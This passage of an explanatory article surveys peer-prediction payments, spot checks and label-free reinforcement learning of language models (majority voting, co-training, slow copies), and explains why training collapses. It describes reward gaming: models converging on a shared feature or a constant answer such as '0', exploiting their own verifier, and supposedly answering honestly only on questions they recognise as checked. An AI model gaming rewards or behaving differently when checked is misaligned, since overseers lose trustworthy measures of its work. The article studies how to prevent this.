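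Under the general theorem, a flat payment never needs more checks than a peer payment, as long as everyone reporting the low-quality signal would be the better-paid equilibrium with no checks and no effort costs. Assuming that each value of the low-quality signal is equally likely, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that this condition holds for every payment they knew of that doesn't require the signal probabilities, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues. The result holds because a peer payment makes each player's best choice depend on the group. If everyone else reports the low-quality signal, the checks have to outweigh what a player loses by disagreeing with them, whereas with a flat payment the checks only have to outweigh the effort.

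They cite their own peer-grading system as practical evidence for the flat payment, and report that it worked well in a large class over three years. They describe the experimental results on peer-prediction payments as mixed, with three studies finding honest reporting and players in the Halloween experiment settling on uninformative equilibria.

### Where the agreement payment still helps

The last row of the table shows the best case for keeping the agreement payment. If the players have no shared feature to use, two honest systems earn more than two idle ones without any checks, whereas a flat payment needs checks on a third of the reports to make effort worthwhile. The agreement payment is less secure without those checks, because a system with an idle partner has no reason to work until a third of the reports are checked.

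The 52% figure also depends on a correct checked answer earning only 1 point. If the designer checks 5% of the reports and raises that reward to just over 20 points, the systems earn more by both being honest than by using the word count. At about 32 points, a system has a reason to become honest even if its partner doesn't. However, large, rare rewards make training noisier, and they would also let a flat payment work with fewer checks.

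A flat payment is much less useful for training a language model than for paying people. A student who knows that any essay might be checked has a reason to grade every essay carefully. A model in training learns nothing from a flat reward, so if the designer checks 1% of 10,000 questions, the model learns from only 100 of them. An agreement payment lets it learn from the other 9,900, but it may also learn to use a shared feature.

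Trusted answers may also be available only for the easier questions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the designer can check any item, that the trusted evaluator is noisy but unbiased, and that players use the same strategy throughout. If a model can recognise the kinds of question that have trusted answers, it could answer those honestly and base its other answers on the shared feature.

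A scheme can need fewer trusted answers if it treats players differently. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a 2015 scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Students at the top earn rewards for matching trusted grades, and those in the layers below earn peer-prediction payments. If the top layer has enough reason to be honest, so does the next layer, and so on down. In the 80% example, a system whose partner is honest earns 0.18 by being honest and nothing by using the word count. But the students have to know which layer they are in. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's result also doesn't cover this scheme, since it applies only to schemes that treat everyone alike.

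Another approach is to use the reports to choose which items to check. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies such schemes and measures the work they require by how often a teaching assistant has to grade when all the students are honest.

A simple version for the two 80% systems would pay each of them 1 point for a match, check every disagreement, and pay 1.5 points to whichever system was right. Suppose B answers by word count. When A's own answer differs from B's, A earns 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points on average by reporting it and only 1 by matching B, so both systems answering by word count is no longer an equilibrium. Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, but honest systems disagree on 32% of questions, and the designer needs a trusted answer for each of those. The incentive also depends on a system sometimes departing from word count, because two systems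 that always use it never disagree and never trigger a check.

Peer reports can also directly reduce the number of checks. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) cites Goel and Faltings's Deep Bayesian Trust Mechanism as an example. The paper also suggests improving the rewards for checked items, using research on which scoring rules best encourage effort when the correct answer is known.

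## What happens when a language model is paid to agree with itself?

Agreement training can use just one model. In majority-vote training, a single model supplies all the responses, so every player has the same weights, and an update that makes one player say "yes" more often does the same to the others. In the earlier yes/no example, a system that switched to "always yes" on its own lost reward until its partner followed, but players that share weights can't switch separately.

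Zuo and colleagues call their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test problems, though without seeing their answers.

### Why the vote helps at first

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a maths problem 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. Among 64 responses, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one about 6 at most, so the right answer almost always wins the vote. Training then raises the 40% toward 100%, making the model more reliable at giving what was already its most common answer.

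Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can greatly improve its accuracy. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition. Its average accuracy across four test sets rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it fell slightly on graduate-level science questions. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest of five levels of maths problems but only 17 on the hardest, where it knew less to begin with.

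At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the wrong answer the vote picked, so they correctly receive zero reward.

The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is, though. Suppose 11 of 64 responses share the most common answer, which is wrong, and the other 53 give various other wrong answers. Those 53 correctly receive a reward of zero, so 83% of the rewards are correct. But after the usual subtraction of the mean and division by the standard deviation, each of the 11 matching responses scores about +2.2 and each of the others about −0.46, so the update still pushes the model toward the most common wrong answer.

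In one experiment, the trained model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of the starting model's vote. If training had only taught the model to repeat its initial favourite answer to each question, its accuracy would have stopped at the level of that vote. What the model learns from one question evidently changes its answers to others, and this transfer accounts for part of the gain, though it can also badly damage the model.

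### Reward rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on larger sets of problems and tested it on separate ones. On 17,398 problems from the DAPO collection, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked at roughly double the starting level after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, whereas training on true labels continued to improve the model.

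The reward and the *KL divergence* both jumped just as accuracy fell. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

This is the "always yes" equilibrium again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem.

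He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried to avoid the collapse by varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting failed eventually. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The number of training questions did make a difference.

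| Model | Training questions | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 | Collapse after more than two passes through the data |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000, with the most stable settings | Collapse after about 1,000 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 512 to 16,384 | Collapse within 600 steps |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | No collapse in 600 steps |

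This result is surprising because more data usually makes training safer. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises isolated answers when it trains on 32 questions, but has to change its general behaviour when it trains on 512. They found that the KL divergence after 600 steps was about twice as large with 512 questions as with 32. That difference seems small for explaining why one model still worked and the other was ruined, so memorisation may be only part of the reason. The result still helps explain why TTRL worked on AIME, which had only 30 problems that year.

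Models also differ in how long they train before failing. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within about 200. A related Qwen model, already trained on another model's worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout.

### What the vote does to a single question

He and colleagues prove a theorem about one question at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. Each round, the trainer rewards that answer and applies a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the model as it was before the round. If training carried each round to its optimum, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

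$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by the same factor every round. With $\beta = 1$, a probability of 40% would become 64%, then 83%, then 93%. A real update also raises the probability, but by less.

The theorem concludes that $p$ goes to 1, so the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. A probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so the increases also mustn't shrink too quickly. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the probability of a wrong majority answer grows in the same way as that of a right one.

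He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately. They rewarded confidence instead of using a vote, but the two methods sharpen the model's preferences in a similar way. After training, the model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

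Yet training a model on wrong answers to some problems could improve its answers to others. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's initial vote was almost always wrong, and trained it on its votes. After 100 steps, all the votes were wrong, but the model's scores on two competitions had improved.

The theorem doesn't cover these effects on other problems, and it can't explain the usual form of collapse. If training only made the model settle on the answer it initially gave most often to each question, different questions would keep different answers, and a model whose most common answers were good at the start would stay good.

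### How one question shifts the answers to others

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that collapse comes from the parameters that questions share. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The log-odds of "yes" on question $i$, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "no", are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

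The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects all of them, with strength $\lambda$. In a language model, $v$ could represent a tendency to pick a particular number or to give short answers.

When the trainer draws three responses and rewards the majority, the average push on a question's log-odds is proportional to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes". The push is toward "yes" when $p$ is above one half and toward "no" when it is below. If half the questions lean each way equally, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel.

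The table shows what happens if a little random noise then shifts every question slightly toward "yes", raising all the log-odds by 0.2.

| Chance of "yes" on the two halves | After the shift | Average push on the shared parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 65% and 45% | +0.021, further toward "yes" |
| 90% and 10% | 92% and 12% | −0.008, back toward "no" |

The bias grows on questions where the language model is undecided, because the shift strengthens the "yes" votes and weakens the "no" votes. It has less effect where the language model is confident. In this model, the boundary between the two cases is where the language model gives its preferred answer about 79% of the time.

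Collapse then depends on whether the shared bias grows large enough to override the answers to individual questions before they settle. Each question gradually settles on its own answer and is no longer at risk, but its own parameter changes only when that question comes up, while the shared parameter changes at every step. Doubling the number of questions roughly doubles the number of steps before the answers settle, so the shared bias has about twice as long to grow. It grows exponentially, so even a tiny bias can overwhelm the questions that lean the other way.

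Ding derives a critical number of questions from this race. With the constant that fits the simulations, it is

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $F_0$ is the initial push on a question toward its preferred answer and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest that push can be. If the model starts out 62% sure of each answer and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the formula gives about 500 questions. In simulations with these values, the threshold was 536. Well above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward approached its maximum. Halving $\lambda$ roughly quadruples the threshold, and changing the batch size has little effect.

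Questions can also protect each other. A step that makes the model surer of "yes" on one question may make it surer of whatever it already prefers on the others, as it would if it had learned a useful general skill. Ding calls this *prediction-aligned coupling*. Let $k_u$ be the strength of the harmful coupling, $k_s$ that of the protective one and $k_d$ the part of an update that affects only its own question. The shared bias then grows by a factor whose logarithm is

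$$\ln(F^*/F_0)\,\frac{N k_u}{k_d + N k_s}.$$

Without protection, this increases indefinitely with $N$. Protection makes it level off, and if $k_s$ is large enough relative to $k_u$, adding questions never causes collapse.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its task was to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, Ding subtracted the network's score for the same digits with the two halves swapped, which cancels any bias common to all inputs. That version never collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in nearly every run. So the harmful coupling was necessary for collapse in this network.

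The theory was less good at forecasting. Ding measured the couplings before training, simulated each run and compared the predicted chance of collapse with the outcome. If a chance above one half counts as a prediction of collapse, the forecasts were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. They ranked the risks well but usually underestimated them, partly because the couplings change as a network learns. One network started with almost no questions in the danger zone and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test the theory on a pretrained language model, where answers are rarely binary and many biases compete.

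### Why wrong votes can produce the right update

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) also starts from shared parameters but reaches a more hopeful result. Each training step combines the updates from many questions. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little harm to the model's output on its own question, and the overall harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

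If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the combined error from 256 questions is only about 16 times as large as a typical single error. Anything the questions have in common grows 256-fold, so the true signal outweighs the errors if the questions share a direction of improvement.

Wilson and colleagues checked this on five Qwen and Llama models. They compared pairs of updates by their cosine, which is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Two updates computed from true labels on different questions had cosines of 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. When one of the two used majority votes instead, the range was 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they could not distinguish the direction of the majority-vote updates from that of the true-label updates.

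In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined majority-vote update still raised expected accuracy on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also tested the model on 134 hard problems, almost all absent from the training data. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66.

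They also corrupted the true labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact. When they flipped the same proportion by length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine with the true update fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 31% this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true one.

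However, the comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong, because training on true labels produces no update for them. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every response is wrong but one wrong answer is popular, majority voting still trains the model toward that answer, and the measured agreement doesn't include these cases.

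Similar updates also produced models that differed in accuracy. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's vote on 500 maths problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. In the majority-vote run, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training questions had already grown from 9 to 15 points.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Different time scales explain most of the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues followed one model for 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model improved for at least 400 before it declined. Ding's mechanism needs only a slight shared bias, which then grows by reinforcing itself, and errors that look unrelated at the start can contain one. The errors Wilson and colleagues measured may have contained such a bias, since over nine consecutive steps they accumulated slightly faster than they would have if each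 had pointed in a random direction.

The accounts conflict over which questions to use. Wilson and colleagues expect fresh, diverse questions to help errors cancel, and warn that errors may build up when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. Ding expects a larger set to be more dangerous. An experiment by He and colleagues that varied the number of questions supports Ding's view. Each step used 32 questions, so over 600 steps each question in a set of 32 came up 600 times, while each question in a set of 16,384 came up little more than once on average. Training was stable with the small set and collapsed with the large one.

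However, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the true signal outweighs the noise only in batches of more than about 40 or 50 questions, so the batches of 32 that He and colleagues used may have been too small for errors to cancel. Ding predicts that larger batches would hardly help. A long run with fresh questions in batches of several hundred would fairly test which view is right.

### Which remedies prevent collapse?

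Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of questions with true labels and keeping the best version. This preserves the earlier gains but doesn't allow training to continue. A trainer without labels could watch for the sudden jump in reward and KL divergence, though by then accuracy is already falling.

He et al. suggest using the timing of collapse to choose a model for later training on true labels, since models that took longer to collapse also gained more from such training. They call this test label-free, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and checking that requires true labels.

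Training on a small set prevented collapse for 600 steps. This suits a user who only wants to adapt a model to a few dozen problems, but it is unsuitable for training on many unlabelled questions. Ding suggests splitting a large set into small chunks, which might work, but he hasn't tested it.

A penalty for diverging from the starting model could in principle do more. Suppose the starting model ends with "0" once in a million responses. A model that always ends with "0" then has a KL divergence of at least $\ln(10^6)$, or about 13.8. At a weight of 0.001, the value Shafayat and colleagues used, a penalty on the whole response would subtract about 0.014 points, which is negligible against a reward of 1. At a weight of 0.1, it would subtract 1.38 points, more than the reward for the constant answer. But at that same weight, it would subtract only about 0.09 points for a wrong answer that the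 starting model already gave 40% of the time. A large enough penalty can therefore deter answers the starting model rarely gives, but it does little to deter common mistakes. In He and colleagues' experiments, varying the penalty affected when the models collapsed much more than whether they collapsed.

Filtering questions by consistency means keeping those on which the responses mostly agree. In Ding's model, questions with at least 79% agreement resist a shared bias, and simulated populations made up only of such questions never collapsed. However, the Transformer failed in 17 of 42 runs, which suggests that real networks are less safe. Filtering also discards the questions from which the language model has most to learn and keeps those on which it is confidently wrong.

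Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead reward consistency in the model's reasoning. Their method, CoVo, calculates at each point in a response how likely the model is to give each of the final answers found among its samples. A response gets a higher reward if its answer is the most likely one at most points and no other answer overtakes it late in the reasoning. CoVo also gives a bonus for less predictable steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on a set of maths problems after training with this reward, compared with 51.8% after training on true labels.

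This would catch a response that works toward one answer and then writes "0", but not a model for which "0" is the most likely answer throughout, because its response would be consistent. Zhang and colleagues' bonus discourages that outcome but doesn't rule it out.

A trainer can also reward variety across questions, much as payments based on mutual information do. Ding added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced within each batch. In simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Without planning or a partner, the network had learned a balanced rule that had nothing to do with the sums, the equivalent of answering by word count.

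Another idea is to take the vote once, before training, and keep those labels so that they can't drift toward a single answer. But Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, yet produced much less of the update that true labels would.

The reward can instead come from the model acting as its own verifier. A study by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct, and that judgement became the reward. After about 200 steps, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own verifier. Their accuracy then recovered, with more than half of the rewards correct, while the true success rate kept rising.

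That is the most encouraging result among these remedies, but Countdown answers are unusually easy to check because the verifier only has to do some arithmetic. The base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, though a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. When checking an answer is as hard as finding it, the verifier would probably make the same mistakes as the solver.

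Training the model beforehand on examples with explicit reasoning may help too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Llama models did poorly with noisy or self-generated rewards without this training. A fast-rising reward was a bad sign even with true labels. Trained on eight maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward in 55 steps and gained 11 points on a separate test, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 30. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the fast learners were memorising answers with reasoning that didn't support them. Better preparation gives majority voting a better starting point, but a model can still earn as much reward as before by giving the same answer to every question.

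If the reward scores enough questions against true labels instead of the model's own vote, honest answers earn more than a constant answer. Suppose a model's responses match its vote 70% of the time and are right 60% of the time, and that the constant answer is never right. If a fraction $q$ of the questions have true labels, honest answers earn $0.7(1-q) + 0.6q$ on average and the constant answer earns $1-q$. Honest answers earn more once $q$ exceeds one third. For a model that matches its own vote 95% of the time and is right 70% of the time, about 7% is enough. As with spot checks, the model must not be able to tell the labelled questions from the rest.

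## Is a different model a better partner?

In 1998, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed *co-training*, a method in which two learners train each other. Their example was a program that decided whether a web page was the home page of a university course. One classifier used only the words on the page, and the other used only the words in links pointing to it. Both started with a few pages that people had labelled. Each classifier then labelled the new pages it was most confident about, and the other trained on those labels.

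This works because different pages are hard for each classifier. A page may contain little more than a timetable, which gives the page classifier almost no evidence, while a link to it reads "my machine learning course". The link classifier can then supply a label that the page classifier couldn't have produced. If both classifiers made the same mistakes on the same pages, neither could improve the other. Blum and Mitchell's theory assumed that the two sources of evidence were independent given the true label.

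Co-RL applies this idea to language models by having two models with separate parameters supply each other's pseudo-labels. It starts without any true labels, so it relies on what the models learned in earlier training to point them toward the right answers.

### Two models that label each other's answers

In the text experiments, each model writes 12 responses to a question and gets a reward of 1 for each response that matches the other model's majority answer. Suppose A answers "12" nine times and "15" three times, while B answers "15" seven times and "12" five times. A is rewarded for matching B's majority answer, "15", so after the usual normalisation its three "15" responses score +1.73 each and its nine "12" responses score −0.58 each. B is rewarded for matching A's majority answer, "12", so its five "12" responses score +1.18 each and its seven "15" responses score −0.85 each. Each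 model moves toward the other's answer, so it isn't yet obvious which answer they will settle on.

Before any training, Yang and colleagues measured how much the errors of different models overlap, using one response from each model to each of 500 maths problems.

| Pair | Exactly one is right | Both give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and a second response from itself | 19.0% | 5.2% |
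| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 1.8% |

In all five pairs of models from different families, one model was right and the other wrong on at least 29.4% of the problems. In the other seven pairs, this happened on at most 24.6%.

The advantage of a partner from a different family may be larger than the table shows, because training uses votes rather than single responses. A model that is right 70% of the time on a problem will give one right and one wrong response in 42% of pairs, but two votes of 12 responses each will usually both pick the right answer. Voting therefore removes much of a model's disagreement with itself, but less of the disagreement between two models that favour different answers.

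### Which answer wins?

Yang and colleagues analyse one question at a time, and treat all wrong answers as if they were the same answer. Suppose $C$ of a model's $K$ responses are right. The update then changes the log-odds of the right answer in proportion to

$$\pm\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K},$$

with a plus sign if the label is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The change is largest when half the responses are right, and zero when they all agree.

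When a model votes alone, its own responses determine whether its probability $p$ of answering correctly rises or falls. It rises toward 1 if it starts above one half and falls toward 0 if it starts below.

In a pair, the partner determines the sign. Let $V(p)$ be the probability that a vote is right. Then

$$\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q(p_A)\,[2V(p_B) - 1], \qquad \frac{dp_B}{dt} = q(p_B)\,[2V(p_A) - 1],$$

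where $q$ is always positive and sets the speed. If both models start above one half, both rise, and if both start below it, both fall. If they start on opposite sides, they move toward each other, and the outcome depends on which crosses one half first.

The model that starts closer to one half always crosses it first. The proof uses a function $F(p)$ that is zero at one half and increases equally on both sides. Under the equations, $F(p_A) - F(p_B)$ stays constant, so the model that starts closer stays closer until it crosses. From then on, both models are on the same side and move in the same direction. The starting distances are equal when $p_A + p_B = 1$, which gives the theorem that both models reach the right answer if $p_A + p_B$ is above 1 and the wrong one if it is below 1.

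In Yang and colleagues' example, model A answers a question correctly 90% of the time and model B 20% of the time. A's vote is almost always right and B's is almost always wrong, so A gets worse at first while B improves. With 12 responses each, B's accuracy initially rises nearly three times as fast as A's falls, because B's answers are more mixed. B's accuracy passes 50% while A's is still above 50%, and then both rise to 100%.

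The theorem also shows that a weaker partner can make a model fail. If A is right 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, A's accuracy initially falls about twice as fast as B's rises. A's accuracy soon drops below one half, and both models end up at 0. A would have reached the right answer if it had trained alone.

The table applies these cases to a set of questions where A is the better model on half and B is better by the same margin on the other half.

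| Chance of being right: better model, worse model | Average accuracy at the start | Each model trained alone | Trained as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6, 0.3 | 45% | 50% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that pairing enlarges the set of starting points from which both models reach the right answer. The same theorem implies that it enlarges the set from which both reach the wrong answer by the same amount. Where one model would have ended up right and the other wrong, pairing leads both to the more consistent model's answer. This helps if the right model is usually the more consistent one when the two disagree, which seems plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes tend to differ from one another, but less so for questions with a popular wrong answer.

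The theorem also requires both models to learn at the same rate. If the trainer kept A fixed at 60%, A's vote would be right about three times out of four, and B's accuracy would rise from 30%. A slower learner has more influence over its partner, so a trainer who knew which model was better could slow that model down, but this is hard to know without true labels.

The theorem treats all wrong answers as one, so it underestimates how often B's vote is right when B's mistakes are scattered. If B is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, B's vote will usually be right, but the theorem assumes it will usually be wrong.

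The theorem also makes wrong labels look more harmful than they are, because it assumes that a wrong label from B rewards every wrong response from A. In the actual algorithm, if B's label is "15" and A never answers "15", all of A's responses get a reward of 0 and A learns nothing from the question. A model that votes alone can't benefit from this, since its label is always an answer it has just given. This may be a better reason to pair different families than the theorem, because Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer as Llama-3.1-8B on only 1.8% of the problems.

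### How much did a partner add?

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of language models, a smaller pair (Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) and a larger pair (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B). They trained all four on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In the full version of the method, one model in each pair saw the problems as reworded by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. For example, a question about the asymptotes of a function became one about the temperature of a chemical reaction over time. The table gives average scores on seven tests (three in maths, three in programming and one in science).

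| Model | Before training | Self-voting | Paired | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Paired training improved the four models by 3.0 to 7.9 points, with an average of 5.8. Self-voting alone accounted for 3.9 points of that average, and the partner and the rewording together added about 2.

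Paired models also scored slightly higher than models trained on true labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lead came from the four-choice science test, where the paired model scored 31.3% and the model trained on true labels scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Without that test, the model trained on true labels leads 63.5 to 62.8. The other three paired models stay ahead without it.

The gap between pairing and self-voting was much larger at the end of training. Self-voting collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B, and both models finished about 22 points below their paired versions on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The gaps on this test in the main results are only 2.0 and 4.6 points, presumably because the self-voting scores there come from before the decline. The main benefit of a partner may therefore be that the trainer doesn't have to know when to stop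 training.

A pair uses twice as much computation as one model, so Yang and colleagues also trained both models separately by self-voting and pooled their answers. The pooled answers of models trained together scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than the pooled answers of models trained separately, across two text pairs and two training sets for a pair that also handled images. But the two partners didn't always benefit equally. On three maths tests, Qwen2.5-3B scored only 0.3 points higher with a partner than without one, while its weaker partner, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 10 points higher.

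They then compared three ways to make a pair more diverse. A self-voting model agrees with its own label source on 100% of questions by definition. At the end of training, the majority answers of two separately updated models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of questions. Models from different families agreed on 68.4%, and on 60.4% when one of them also trained on reworded questions. The correlation between disagreement and improvement over self-voting was 0.88.

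That correlation comes from only 12 runs, three for each of four models, and the three kinds of pair differ in more than their disagreement. A partner from another family may also be stronger or weaker, and the rewording gives a model new training text written by DeepSeek-R1. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the combined changes than for disagreement as the cause.

Experiments with unequal partners help separate these explanations. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4 with Qwen2.5-3B as a partner, although the smaller model started 8 points behind, and both models improved. With Llama-3.1-8B, which also started behind it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2. When the 3B model acted only as a teacher, the 7B model reached 55.8, still above its 54.9 from self-voting. So a partner doesn't have to be better on average to be useful, and the choice of model family made less difference here than having a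 partner that also learned.

Pairing also worked for models that answer questions about images. It beat self-voting in six of eight comparisons and scored less than 0.2 points lower in the other two. In another experiment, each model in a ring of three supplied labels to the next, and all five models tested this way improved.

Yang and colleagues report no collapse in any of their paired runs, but the runs were short. The text models made two passes through their training questions in batches of 128, which comes to fewer than 200 steps because MATH contains only 12,500 problems. Self-voting collapsed within the same period on Qwen2.5-7B, so the paired version was more stable under equal conditions. However, Shafayat and colleagues' self-voting model improved for at least 400 steps before it failed, so a stable run of under 200 steps is weak evidence that longer ones would be stable. The largest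 models in the paired runs had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The models still disagreed on 20% to 40% of questions when training ended. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the theorem predicts that both models will eventually settle on the same side of every question. The runs may have stopped before that happened. If a partner is useful because it disagrees, the benefit should shrink as the models learn to agree.

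### Rephrased questions and slow copies

A theory that considers one question at a time can't represent the most familiar kind of collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to every question. If both models in a pair always answer "0", every response earns a reward of 1 and neither model changes. The theorem doesn't establish whether a pair would reach this point.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe such a collapse in *Co-rewarding*. A model trained by self-voting correctly worked out that 109 + 33 = 142, then gave 0 as its final answer. They tried to prevent this by giving a model a partner made from itself, rather than one from a second model family.

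In one version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each training question without changing its meaning. The trained model answers both wordings, and its majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. This penalises answers that depend on the exact wording. But both majority answers come from the same weights, and a model that always answers "0" still agrees with itself on both wordings.

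The other version uses a *slow copy*, a second set of weights $\tilde{\theta}$ that follows the trained model's weights $\theta$ at a distance:

$$\tilde{\theta} \leftarrow \alpha\,\tilde{\theta} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

The slow copy answers every question several times, and the trained model gets a reward of 1 for matching the copy's majority answer. Zhang and colleagues start $\alpha$ at 0.99, which moves the copy 1% of the way toward the trained model at each step, and raise $\alpha$ to 0.9999 during training. Many training programs already keep a second copy of the model to measure how far the first has moved, so this version only changes how they use and update that copy. Generating the copy's responses takes extra computation.

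The rephrased version stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH questions may allow more varied rewording. The slow copy stayed stable on both datasets. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO-14k. GSM8K is a test of school-level word problems.

| Label source | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
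| No training | 26.2 | 71.2 |
| The model's own vote | 64.1 | 73.4 |
| Its vote on a rephrased question | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| A slow copy's vote | 91.9 | 77.8 |
| True labels | 85.1 | 83.6 |

The increase from 26% to 92% on GSM8K probably comes more from a change in how the model presents its answers than from new mathematical ability, since it could already solve 71% of the harder MATH-500 problems. On MATH-500, the slow copy gave about half the gain that true labels did.

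A toy calculation helps explain why a slow partner delays collapse. Suppose a model has a small tilt toward one constant answer, and its label source may have one too. At each step, the model's tilt grows by a tenth of the label source's tilt. The fraction is arbitrary, and a real model's tilt would stop growing once it always gave that answer, but the calculation is still useful for comparing partners.

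| Label source | Growth of the model's tilt after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 14,000 times |
| A second learning model with the same tilt | 14,000 times |
| A second learning model with no tilt at first | 6,900 times |
| A second learning model with an equal, opposite tilt | Shrinks to almost nothing |
| A copy that moves 1% closer at each step | 31 times |
| A copy that moves 0.01% closer at each step | 11 times |
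| A frozen copy | 11 times |

When a model labels its own answers, the tilt reinforces itself and grows exponentially, as in Ding's account of collapse. The same happens to two learning models that start with the same tilt. If only one of them has a tilt, it spreads to the other, and the pair reaches any given level of tilt only slightly later. The equations for Co-RL behave this way when both models are undecided about a question, with a shared tilt growing and opposite tilts cancelling.

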